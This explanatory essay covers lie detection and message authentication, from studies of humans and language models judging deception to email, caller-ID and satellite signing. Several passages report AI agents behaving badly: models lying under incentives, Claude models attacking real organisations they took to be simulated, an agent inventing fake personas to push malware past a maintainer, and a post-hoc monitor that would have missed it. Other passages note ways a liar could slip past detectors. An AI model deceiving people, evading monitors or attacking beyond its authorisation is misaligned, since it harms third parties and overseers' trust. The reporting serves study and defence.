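Lies may be much more common among speakers with a reason to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models dealt with a customer under conflicting incentives. 18 models lied in about a quarter of the relevant rounds without being told to, and in about 69 per cent when told to. If a quarter of claims were lies, 75 per cent of the 90-per-cent detector's alarms would be correct. The simulated customer was less likely to detect a lie when it initially trusted the agent more.

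### Judging the words

People are poor at detecting lies without special methods. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2023) found that people were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time and judged 59 to 64 per cent of messages to be true. According to the research reviewed in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), police officers do not do significantly better, though structured interviews and checklists can raise accuracy to around 70 per cent.

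Language models had a stronger bias towards "true" in Markowitz and Hancock's tests, accepting 67 to 99 per cent of messages. But the bias can reverse. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged people in 12 studies. It was most accurate, at 57.7 per cent, when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and there it was biased towards "true". When it judged interrogations about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the people liars.

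In a university report, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, Higley (2025) reports that the model in one of these studies correctly identified 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truths. It flagged the other 80.5 per cent of truths as lies, so a flag multiplied the odds that a statement was a lie by only 1.07. A detector with this bias is least accurate where most people are honest. In interviews on which people score above 70 per cent, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent when the proportion of liars was realistic.

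The wording of the prompt can also change the direction of the bias. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that small models leaned towards "true" when given a simple prompt, but towards "lie" when told to reason step by step. Two larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, leaned towards "true" with both prompts. These models are now old, so their accuracy doesn't establish what a current one can do. A hospital using a newer model would still need to measure its errors on both lies and truths, with the prompt it planned to use.

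Programs trained specifically to detect lies in text do better. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a meta-analysis of 3,653 of them found an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent. They tested whether a liar could defeat such a detector by rewording. Their detector was 78 per cent accurate on short personal stories, some true and some invented. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, each had up to ten attempts to change the detector's verdict by rewriting a story, and they saw the detector's confidence score after every attempt.

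| Rewriter | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

The experiment used only stories that the detector had classified correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence, so none was borderline. Pfründer and colleagues think the model made general changes that the detector associated with truth, while people used signs of lying in a more targeted way. Only the lies matter for the robot, because a synthetic has no reason to make a true claim sound false. Hiding the confidence score would make practice harder, but a synthetic could still practise on a similar detector of its own.

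### Lies told by language models

When a machine seems to lie, researchers can ask the same model the same question in a neutral setting and see whether its answer changes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used this method to collect about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. In one setting, a model answered a factual question correctly, then denied the fact while playing a public-relations representative. A second round of checking still changed about a quarter of the labels, because lies were hard to distinguish from confusion.

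The researchers trained detectors to recognise some types of lie and tested them on others. They measured performance by the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training raised this probability from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but it was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. The detectors had apparently learned superficial features of each setting. One trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work well on role-play.

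A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without any such training when Hopkins and colleagues asked it whether its answers were lies. In earlier tests of this approach, Anthropic reported an average of 0.82, or 0.88 with its best method. The newer result is impressive, but half of the test examples were lies. If the scores for lies and truths follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.98 means correctly classifying about 93 per cent of each. If only one answer in 100 were a lie, about one in nine of the answers flagged as lies would actually be lies.

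Most of the prompts in this experiment also included the instructions that had pressured the model to lie. A robot questioning a synthetic at the door wouldn't have those instructions. These detectors, like any lie detector, would also miss a sincere mistake.

### Judging the face and voice

A robot could also watch how a person behaves. In *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (2019), Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues showed people videos of robberies and had a human and a humanoid robot called iCub question them. The participants told the truth about one robbery and lied about the other to protect a relative. With both interviewers, they took longer to answer and had wider pupils when they lied.

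The researchers trained a program on these signs and tested it on people who were not in the training data. With data from both interviewers, it was 69 per cent accurate. With data from the robot's interviews alone, it flagged 44 of 50 lies and 29 of 50 truths. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of a lie by 0.88/0.58, or about 1.5. If one visitor in 100 were lying, a flag would raise the probability of a lie from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, which is too small an increase to justify keeping the door shut.

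The participants wore eye-tracking glasses in a room with controlled lighting, and a person marked the start and end of each answer by hand. A robot in a hospital corridor would have worse data, and some nurses would answer slowly because they were tired. A synthetic could avoid showing these signs by answering at a normal speed and keeping any pupils it had the same size.

### Learning whom to trust

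A speaker's record may be better evidence than the speaker's manner if the robot can later check whether earlier claims were true. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues tested this in *Would a robot trust you?* (2019) with Pepper, a humanoid robot that had to find a sticker in one of two places. Some people always pointed to the right place and others always pointed to the wrong one. Pepper recognised each person's face, followed that person's advice six times and recorded what happened.

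The robot used these records to build a separate probability model for each person. When somebody who had always misled it pointed to one of two places, it calculated a 65 per cent chance that the sticker was in the other and looked there. A second version of the software made the sincerity assumption of the older agent languages, that people believe whatever they suggest. With this version, the robot could not learn from six lies in a row and kept following the bad advice.

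The robot made up a short history for each stranger by sampling its memories of other people, giving more weight to recent and surprising memories. A robot that people had often tricked therefore distrusted newcomers. This is a sensible starting guess if new visitors resemble previous ones, but the robot could trust a synthetic because earlier nurses were honest.

The people in the experiment were either always honest or always dishonest, which made them easy to classify. A more patient liar could earn the robot's trust before lying. Vinanzi and colleagues designed the model to change its attitude to a person when bad experiences outnumber good ones, so somebody who had helped 20 times could mislead the robot about 20 times before losing its trust. One lie might be enough to get the morphine. A synthetic that could imitate a helpful person's face would immediately get the trust that person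 had earned.

Robots that work together can sometimes check a report immediately, because several of them can see the same place. In *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots compared lists of the objects they saw. Two robots reporting the same object counted in favour of both, but if one reported an object where the other had a clear view and saw nothing, this counted as evidence against one of them. A trained program combined many such comparisons and updated the level of trust in each robot and each object over time.

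Some of the simulated liars chose the false reports that their neighbours were least likely to contradict, and several could support the same imaginary object. Under these attacks, 98.8 per cent of the robots that the system trusted were honest, and it trusted 93.8 per cent of the honest robots. Both figures fell to about 92 per cent in a simulated warehouse where obstacles blocked some views. But Wang and colleagues assumed that every robot reported its own position truthfully. A liar that could also falsify its position could claim to be looking at a corner hidden from every other robot.

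Discussion is a weaker check than comparing independent observations. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents that each held part of the evidence about an event. One deceptive agent could lead the others to a false conclusion or leave them uncertain. Discussion didn't reliably correct the error and tended to strengthen whichever conclusion the early evidence favoured.

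### Filtering messages between agents

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that combines a check on each message with a record of the agent that sent it. The check uses a language model's attention, the internal values that determine how much weight the model gives to each part of a message. He and colleagues found that these values followed different patterns for different kinds of bad message, and they trained six small classifiers to recognise them, one each for factual errors, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language.

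He and colleagues tested A-Trust on groups of four to six agents under four types of attack. It detected 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages, compared with 50 to 68 per cent when they asked a language model to rate each message. It also flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages when there was no attack. In one set of physics questions, an attack that tried to make the agents refuse their task succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time without A-Trust and 23.5 per cent with it. They report that accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points, but their results include losses of up to 4.1 points.

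The classifiers were weakest at detecting factual errors. On the researchers' own test messages, the classifier for these errors flagged 91 per cent of false messages and 33 per cent of the others. At those rates, if one message in 100 were false, fewer than 3 per cent of alarms would be correct. He and colleagues therefore sent uncertain cases to another model that could search the web. This could help with a claim about physics, but a web search can't establish whether a patient on ward four needs morphine. A well-written lie about the patient would also be clear, relevant and consistent, so it would have none of the faults that the other five classifiers are meant to detect.

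The system's record of each agent produced better results. The system removed any agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 tasks had been suspicious. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but those attackers sent bad messages persistently. An agent that lied in three-quarters of its messages and was otherwise honest could stay below the limit, so the message filter would have to catch each lie. He and colleagues discussed attackers who adapt to the system in this way, but did not test any.

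## Incidents in deployed systems

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts by giving the support system email addresses that did not belong to the accounts' owners. Comparing each address with the one on file would have exposed the false claim.

### The wrong email address

Meta, which owns Instagram, ran an AI-assisted recovery tool called High Touch Support for people who couldn't get into their accounts. An attacker named somebody else's account and supplied their own address. Meta's system sent a password reset link to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password and log in as the owner.

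Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes a Meta lawyer, who wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the address matched the account.

The first press reports focused on Meta's AI support chatbot. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) describes images and videos suggesting that attackers simply asked the chatbot to change the email address on an account and then requested a reset. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reports that the chatbot sent a code to the attacker's address because the attacker asked it to.

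Both versions can be true, since an attacker could ask the chatbot and the code behind it could then fail to reject the request, but they differ on one step. In Meta's version, the link went to an address with no connection to the account. In the other, the chatbot first attached the new address to the account. If that happened, a check made just before sending the link would have passed because the attacker's address was already on file, so the check has to come before anyone can change the record.

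Meta's distinction between the tool and the code path matters for the fix, because ordinary code can compare two addresses, as it could have done with the email from "Dan". Still, "functioned as intended" is too favorable a description of a recovery tool that gave accounts to strangers. Meta created a confused deputy when it let anyone talk to a program that could start a password reset, without ensuring that another part of the system enforced the account owner's rights.

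The system does seem to have checked location. According to Help Net Security, attackers explained in the videos that they used VPN services to make their connections appear to come from near the account's owner. Apparent location is much weaker evidence than distance bounding provides, because an internet connection can pass through another city and many other people live in the owner's city.

Meta told the attorney general of Maine that 20,225 accounts were compromised, that the incident occurred on 17 April, and that it found the flaw on 31 May. Engadget relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites *New York Times* figures that about 34,000 people were affected and roughly 20,000 of them had their accounts compromised. The totals of 20,225 and 34,000 may therefore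 count different things, although the larger one reportedly includes people who temporarily lost control of their profiles, most of whom would probably say that their accounts had been compromised too.

Reports also conflict on whether accounts were protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta said that attackers could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. Security researchers cited by Engadget said that accounts with it turned on were also taken over. Meta's statement deserves more weight because it comes from a formal notice written after the company had examined the flaw, while the researchers' claim dates from the first weekend of publicity. But Meta also had more at stake, because if the researchers were right, its recovery process could bypass the stronger check.

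The attackers targeted prominent accounts, including the Obama White House's, and short usernames they could resell. Meta turned off the tool, cancelled the reset links and promised that the relaunched tool would compare addresses before any reset. That fix doesn't help people who lose both their password and their email account, unless they set up a second contact method in advance.

### The aircraft that nobody saw

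On the morning of 1 March 2025, airline pilots approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts for an aircraft they couldn't see. The alerts came from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that acts on radio replies without authenticating them. Over three hours, it issued instructions to descend to eight airliners. Two of the pilots reported being at about 1,200 feet. Three aircraft broke off their landings. A month earlier, a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near the same airport had killed 67 people.

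The false claims were radio replies in an old format that gives an aircraft's altitude but not its identity. TCAS combined them with its own measurements of distance and direction, which together indicated an aircraft slightly ahead, to the left and a few hundred feet above. It had no way to check that a real aircraft had sent the replies.

In *Unknown Target*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Longo, Ratto and colleagues argued that this was probably a cyber attack. They reconstructed the events from recordings of pilots and controllers and from 110 messages that the aircraft broadcast automatically during the alerts, then ruled out other explanations.

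Faulty equipment was unlikely because two manufacturers had built the affected aircraft over 17 years, yet all showed the same behaviour on the same morning. A real intruder was also unlikely. No fixed position matched the distances measured from different airliners, so the intruder would have had to fly alongside one airliner after another, typically about 370 metres away. Visibility was at least three miles, but no pilot saw such an aircraft and none appeared on the controllers' radar. A small drone might have escaped notice, but it would have had to carry a transponder, keep pace with the airliners at about 80 metres a second and hold its height almost perfectly, since 106 of the 110 messages gave an altitude of exactly 2,300 feet.

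The remaining explanation was a transmitter on the ground that made itself appear closer than it was. Longo and colleagues built one and tested it inside a shielded box, where its replies seemed to come from about 1.9 kilometres nearer than they did. The test showed that their explanation is physically possible, but not that anyone did this in Washington, and the device's signal was too weak to reach an aircraft.

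They also estimated where such a transmitter would have been. A program started with 1,000 possible positions and gave more weight to those that fitted the aircraft's reports. Its best estimate was 892 metres from the centre of the restricted airspace around the vice president's residence. In simulations of this kind of attack, the median error was 855 metres, so the transmitter could have been inside the restricted zone or some way outside it. The calculation also assumed a single, stationary transmitter. In simulations that broke this assumption, the area of likely positions grew about thirtyfold, which gives some warning that the method has failed.

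The paper gives the restricted zone a score of 94.1 per cent, which compares the average likelihood inside the zone with the average inside a circle of equal size around the best estimate. The score can't be the probability that the transmitter was in the zone, because several neighbouring circles could all score above 90 per cent. In their conference slides, however, Longo and colleagues present it as that probability.

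US officials had already offered another explanation. Shepardson (2025), in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone equipment. Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned the Navy and the Secret Service against it. Asked whether this was accurate, FAA head Chris Rocheleau answered "Yes, sir, that is correct", according to DroneXL (2025). In a letter that April, House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote that the FAA had found that the Secret Service operated its counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements. Flying reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the capital region that day.

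"Interference" in the sense of radio noise explains the evidence badly, because noise could drown out or garble replies but is unlikely to have produced the same altitude 106 times. Counter-drone equipment could also send well-formed replies, and Longo and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might inject false aircraft to keep others out of protected airspace. The paper and the FAA may therefore be describing the same transmitter. Government equipment is the best-supported source, given the FAA's own analysis of the radio signals, and there is no separate evidence of a hostile attacker. Longo and colleagues suggest that a foreign state could place a transmitter near a government site to shift the blame, but they also write that "detection alone does not constitute attribution". Nobody has publicly established whether the operator meant to show airliners a false aircraft.

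### False headlines and trading programs

Programs that trade shares on the news can also receive false claims, even through a genuine channel. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1 per cent within minutes, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index by roughly $136 billion. Prices recovered once the agency and the White House denied the report. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

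The false report came from the agency's real account, so a program could not have caught it by checking the source. It needed to look for the same story on a second channel, such as the agency's own news wire or a rival's. Waiting for that confirmation costs money, because a program that trades on news profits by acting before others do.

Commentators at the time blamed programs that scanned Twitter for alarming words. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how many programs read the message. Other trading programs respond only to prices. They may have sold because prices were already falling, or withdrawn their offers to buy, which lets a few sales move the price further. People can also sell within seconds of reading bad news. Separating these effects would require trading firms' private records of what each program had received when it placed its orders.

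A false headline briefly pushed US share prices up on 7 April 2025, while markets were falling because of new US tariffs. Posts on X, formerly Twitter, claimed that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. Hassett had been asked about a pause in a television interview that morning and had given a noncommittal answer. The business channel CNBC put the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a story based on the banner, then later withdrew the story. The S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent, then fell back after the White House called the report fake news.

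Asking for a second source would not have helped much here. A program that sought confirmation from two established news organisations could have found CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters was repeating CNBC. CNBC said it had aired unconfirmed information while reporting on the market's movements, so the jump in prices had helped spread the claim that seemed to explain it.

The role of algorithms is even harder to isolate than in 2013, because so many people were watching for tariff news and wanted to buy. Two days later, the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, excluding China. A program that bought shares on the false headline and kept them would have made a profit, so its owner would have seen no reason in its trading record to change the rule.

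### Told that it was a simulation

A false claim can also come from someone the machine is supposed to believe. In a series of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional company's network. A misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, and several models attacked real organisations. Neither a signature nor a lie detector would have exposed the mistake, because the statement did come from Anthropic, which had the authority to describe its own test and believed what it said.

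Neither company had confirmed that the test machines were isolated, and nobody was watching the tests as they ran. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

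By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it added a fourth incident and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The four models had reached different conclusions.

| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
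| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Continued until the session ended |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, then real | Stopped once it decided the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Continued |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried to quit the task, then continued |

Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. It published a malicious software package in a public catalogue, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

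Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have known that the internet was real by showing separate copies of the model the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted its evidence that way only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise the real internet, but rarely did so while working on a plan that depended on the internet being simulated.

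Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the target was real led it to acknowledge that possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22 per cent of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

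The testers' false statement therefore explains only part of what happened. Anthropic also blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. These conclusions are uncertain because the model's answers changed with the wording of the questions and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state "weakly suggested" that in some cases it was less sure than it claimed. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed with Anthropic to conduct its own investigation.

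Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It correctly worked out that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission to attack because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target. In replays that hinted that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Opus 4.6 never suggested, when Anthropic later questioned it, that its target probably belonged to an unrelated third party, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

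The false belief could also have spread to a second machine. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or severe recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. The false claim would then have passed from the testers' prompt to the model and then to the monitor, as in Lampson's chain of gullible programs. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

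### A second opinion from the same agent

In another incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the machine made the false claims and people had to check them. *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge to solve. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In late July, one agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program and invented several people to persuade the program's maintainer to accept it.

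Reuters (2026) identified the person who exposed it as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Demir warned on the code-sharing site GitHub that the change contained malware. The agent replied from the account that had proposed the change and insisted that it was harmless. A second account, in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, then agreed. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces extracts from AISI's technical report. According to these extracts, the agent planned for the second comment to look like independent feedback, and its first persona thanked the second for "the independent verification".

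This was a small Sybil attack, in which one agent posed as two people. Anyone counting opinions would have found two for the change and one against, all from working GitHub accounts.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer also concluded that the code was malicious and rejected it. Running the code carried some risk, because the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment.

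"I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," Demir said. It is less clear whether the agent knew that he was human. AISI has found mixed evidence about when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it thought the people were part of a test. The agent had also chosen its target because it mistakenly believed that the program was connected to the exercise. In some runs, a prompt that the testers had misconfigured led agents to think that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the right instructions.

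Observers disagree about how surprising this was. Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, reported that AISI called it the first time it had seen deception this severe aimed at a real person, unprompted and in the real world. Anthropic pointed to the "deliberately permissive conditions" of the tests. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That may be fair for the attacks in general, but nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had not expected it to.

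### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

These incidents show that each failure can happen, and the better-documented ones show which step went wrong. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21 per cent, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent trials, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

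Anthropic's search was far larger. After an initial search connected with about 141,000 test runs had missed one incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, since very few of those transcripts can have combined a false statement about the internet with an open connection and an instruction to attack. A better estimate needs a controlled test. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Even these rates are hard to apply elsewhere, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

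A single run can also give a false impression of how a model behaves. In July, Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real, and took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better. When the company later replayed that run from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most replays.

Incidents become known only if somebody notices them. The Washington alerts were hard to miss because pilots reported them by radio, but Meta discovered the flaw more than six weeks after the first recorded Instagram takeover. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions into their systems.

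## What authentication has achieved where it was introduced

Email, the telephone network and satellite navigation all began with receivers that did not verify the sender. A mail server accepted whatever return address a message carried, a phone displayed whatever number came with the call, and a navigation receiver used any signal in the right format. Engineers later added checks to all three, and there are now figures on how many senders use the checks, how often receivers act on a failure, and how much deception has stopped. People who quote the number of senders using the checks often imply that it also shows how much deception has stopped.

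### Forged email addresses

An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address when they pass the message along, and the reader sees the From address. The original system did not require them to match, so a synthetic could send the medicine store an email that appeared to come from the personnel office.

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe the three checks that mail systems added.

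| Check | What the domain's owner publishes | What the receiving server can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | A list of servers allowed to send its mail | The message came from a server on the list for the envelope address | The From address can be different |
| DKIM | A public key | The holder of the private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts | The signing domain can be different from the From address, and honest senders may not sign |
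| DMARC | A policy for messages that fail | The domain in the From address matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | Who wrote the message, and whether it is true |

The DMARC policy can be "reject", "quarantine" (usually the spam folder) or "none", which tells the receiving server to take no action. The owner can also ask for reports of failures. Länge and colleagues recommend starting with "none" and reports, because a badly configured server can make an organisation's own mail fail. They recommend moving to "reject" once the reports show no such failures.

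Many domain owners never make that move. Länge and colleagues scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day for eight months in 2025 and found that the share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6 to 58.4 per cent. At the start, 51.2 per cent of the valid records gave recipients no protection by their definition, and only 26.7 per cent had a policy of rejecting every failing message. The definition is slightly harsh because it includes domains that protect their main name but leave invented subdomains open. Some owners had tried to set a policy but misspelled it, for example as "quarantinei".

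In a larger count, EasyDMARC (2026), which sells email security, found DMARC records on 52.1 per cent of 1.8 million domains, up from 47.7 per cent a year earlier. About 412,000 domains, or 23 per cent, had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". The Internet Society links the gap between having a record and enforcing it to rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024. Anyone sending them at least 5,000 emails a day needed a DMARC record, but a policy of "none" was enough, and many owners adopted nothing stricter.

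Evidence about the effect on forged mail is weaker. Google reported a drop of 265 billion in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users in 2024. That is a large change in senders' behaviour, but it doesn't show how much forgery fell, because the total also drops when legitimate senders, such as newsletter publishers, start signing their mail.

BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports an industry claim that countries with strict DMARC mandates had the biggest falls in phishing emails reaching inboxes. In the United States, the share of phishing emails that servers accepted reportedly fell from 68.8 per cent in 2023 to 14.2 per cent. A mandate doesn't explain the timing of that fall well, since the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt "reject" in 2017. The rules from Google and Yahoo fit the timing better, but they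 applied to senders in every country, and mail companies were improving their spam filters over the same years.

DMARC also can't stop fraud from a genuine domain. The email from "Dan" that fooled Varonis's test agent came from a Gmail account, so it could have passed all three checks. A synthetic can register a domain that looks like the hospital's and give it a correct DMARC record, or break into a real employee's mailbox. Losses reported to the FBI from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier, were about $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. Those totals combine forged addresses, lookalike domains and stolen accounts, so they can't show whether fraudsters have moved from the first method to the other two.

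### Caller ID

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, describes how American phone companies authenticate caller ID. Under the STIR/SHAKEN standards, the company that puts a call on the network signs a short record containing the caller's number and a grade. The company that delivers the call checks the signature with a public key.

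| Grade | What the signing company states |
|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B | It knows its customer but hasn't verified the number |
| C | It can't state either, for example because the call came from abroad |

A valid signature shows only that a particular phone company vouched for the call. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given grade A to 3,978 calls that carried false numbers and played an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice.

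STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, counted more than 1,900 authorised companies at the end of 2025, including over 550 that had joined that year. But according to ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* (2026), a consumer group found that only 4,853 of 11,467 registered phone companies had fully installed the technology. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reports that 85 per cent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. The system works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature.

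The best current figure for calls as they arrive comes from *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, which sells call authentication software. The company found signatures on 54.8 per cent of the calls its customers received. It also estimated how many calls at each grade were robocalls (automated calls).

| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the grade |
|---|---|---|
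| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A call with grade A is therefore about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one with grade C. But grade A calls are so common that they still account for about 39 per cent of the robocalls in the table. This helps to reconcile the TransNexus figures with a complaint, quoted by the FCC, that 48 per cent of illegal calls carry grade A. The grade is useful evidence, but a phone that showed a green tick for every grade A call would show it on many unwanted calls.

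Some of those grades are correct. A telemarketer who rents a number has the right to use it, and many robocalls, such as appointment reminders, are legal. Others must be false. TNS told the FCC that some smaller carriers had given grade A to 57 per cent of their calls from invalid numbers, which no customer could have had the right to use. Banks and their allies examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had grade A or B.

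The FCC blames vague criteria, dishonest companies and resale. A company that sells capacity to a reseller may know the reseller but not the person calling, much as the robot could know the ward nurse but not the porter whose story she passed on. Carriers also earn money from the calls they carry, which makes this worse.

STI-GA can have a company's token revoked, which prevents the company from getting new certificates. In 2025, 99 companies lost their tokens for not paying fees and another 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate the fees. After the FCC ordered more than 2,000 companies off a separate register for non-compliance, seven lost their tokens. STI-GA had good reasons for caution, since some of the companies had another valid registration or quickly corrected theirs. Even so, the published figures suggest that it is easier to remove a company for an unpaid bill than for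 false grades. LEX 18's *Attorney General Russell Coleman fights back against scam calls* reports that 50 state attorneys general are pressing the FCC for stricter enforcement.

Large carriers had to start signing calls by the end of June 2021. FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) helps show whether unwanted calls then fell. It gives the number of robocall complaints to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, in each fiscal year, which ends in September.

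| Fiscal year | Robocall complaints |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 1.16 million |
| 2024 | 1.10 million |
| 2025 | 1.60 million |

Complaints fell by two-thirds in three years, but the number of calls barely changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates by YouMail, a call-blocking company, of between 50 and 55 billion robocalls in each of the past five years. Complaints can fall because carriers block or label more calls, or because people give up complaining. In July 2022 the FCC also ordered carriers to stop carrying calls from one very large car-warranty operation, which would have reduced complaints even without signatures. In 2025 complaints rose by 46 per cent while the number of authorised companies was growing quickly, so changes in complaints are weak evidence of what signatures do.

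The most recent figures are mixed. Scam and unwanted calls fell from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion in 2026, according to the consumer group's report, while the average reported loss to a phone scam rose by nearly 8 per cent to $3,973. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that total robocalls reached 4.35 billion in July, the highest for a year. The whole country introduced the system under the same rules, so there is no group of callers without it for comparison. Signatures more clearly help after a call, when investigators can use them to trace it to the company that put it on the network.

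### Signed messages from satellites

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from messages that give the satellites' orbits and clock data, and from the times at which the signals arrive. A forger can imitate both. Europe's Galileo system now authenticates the messages through a free service called OSNMA, declared operational in July 2025.

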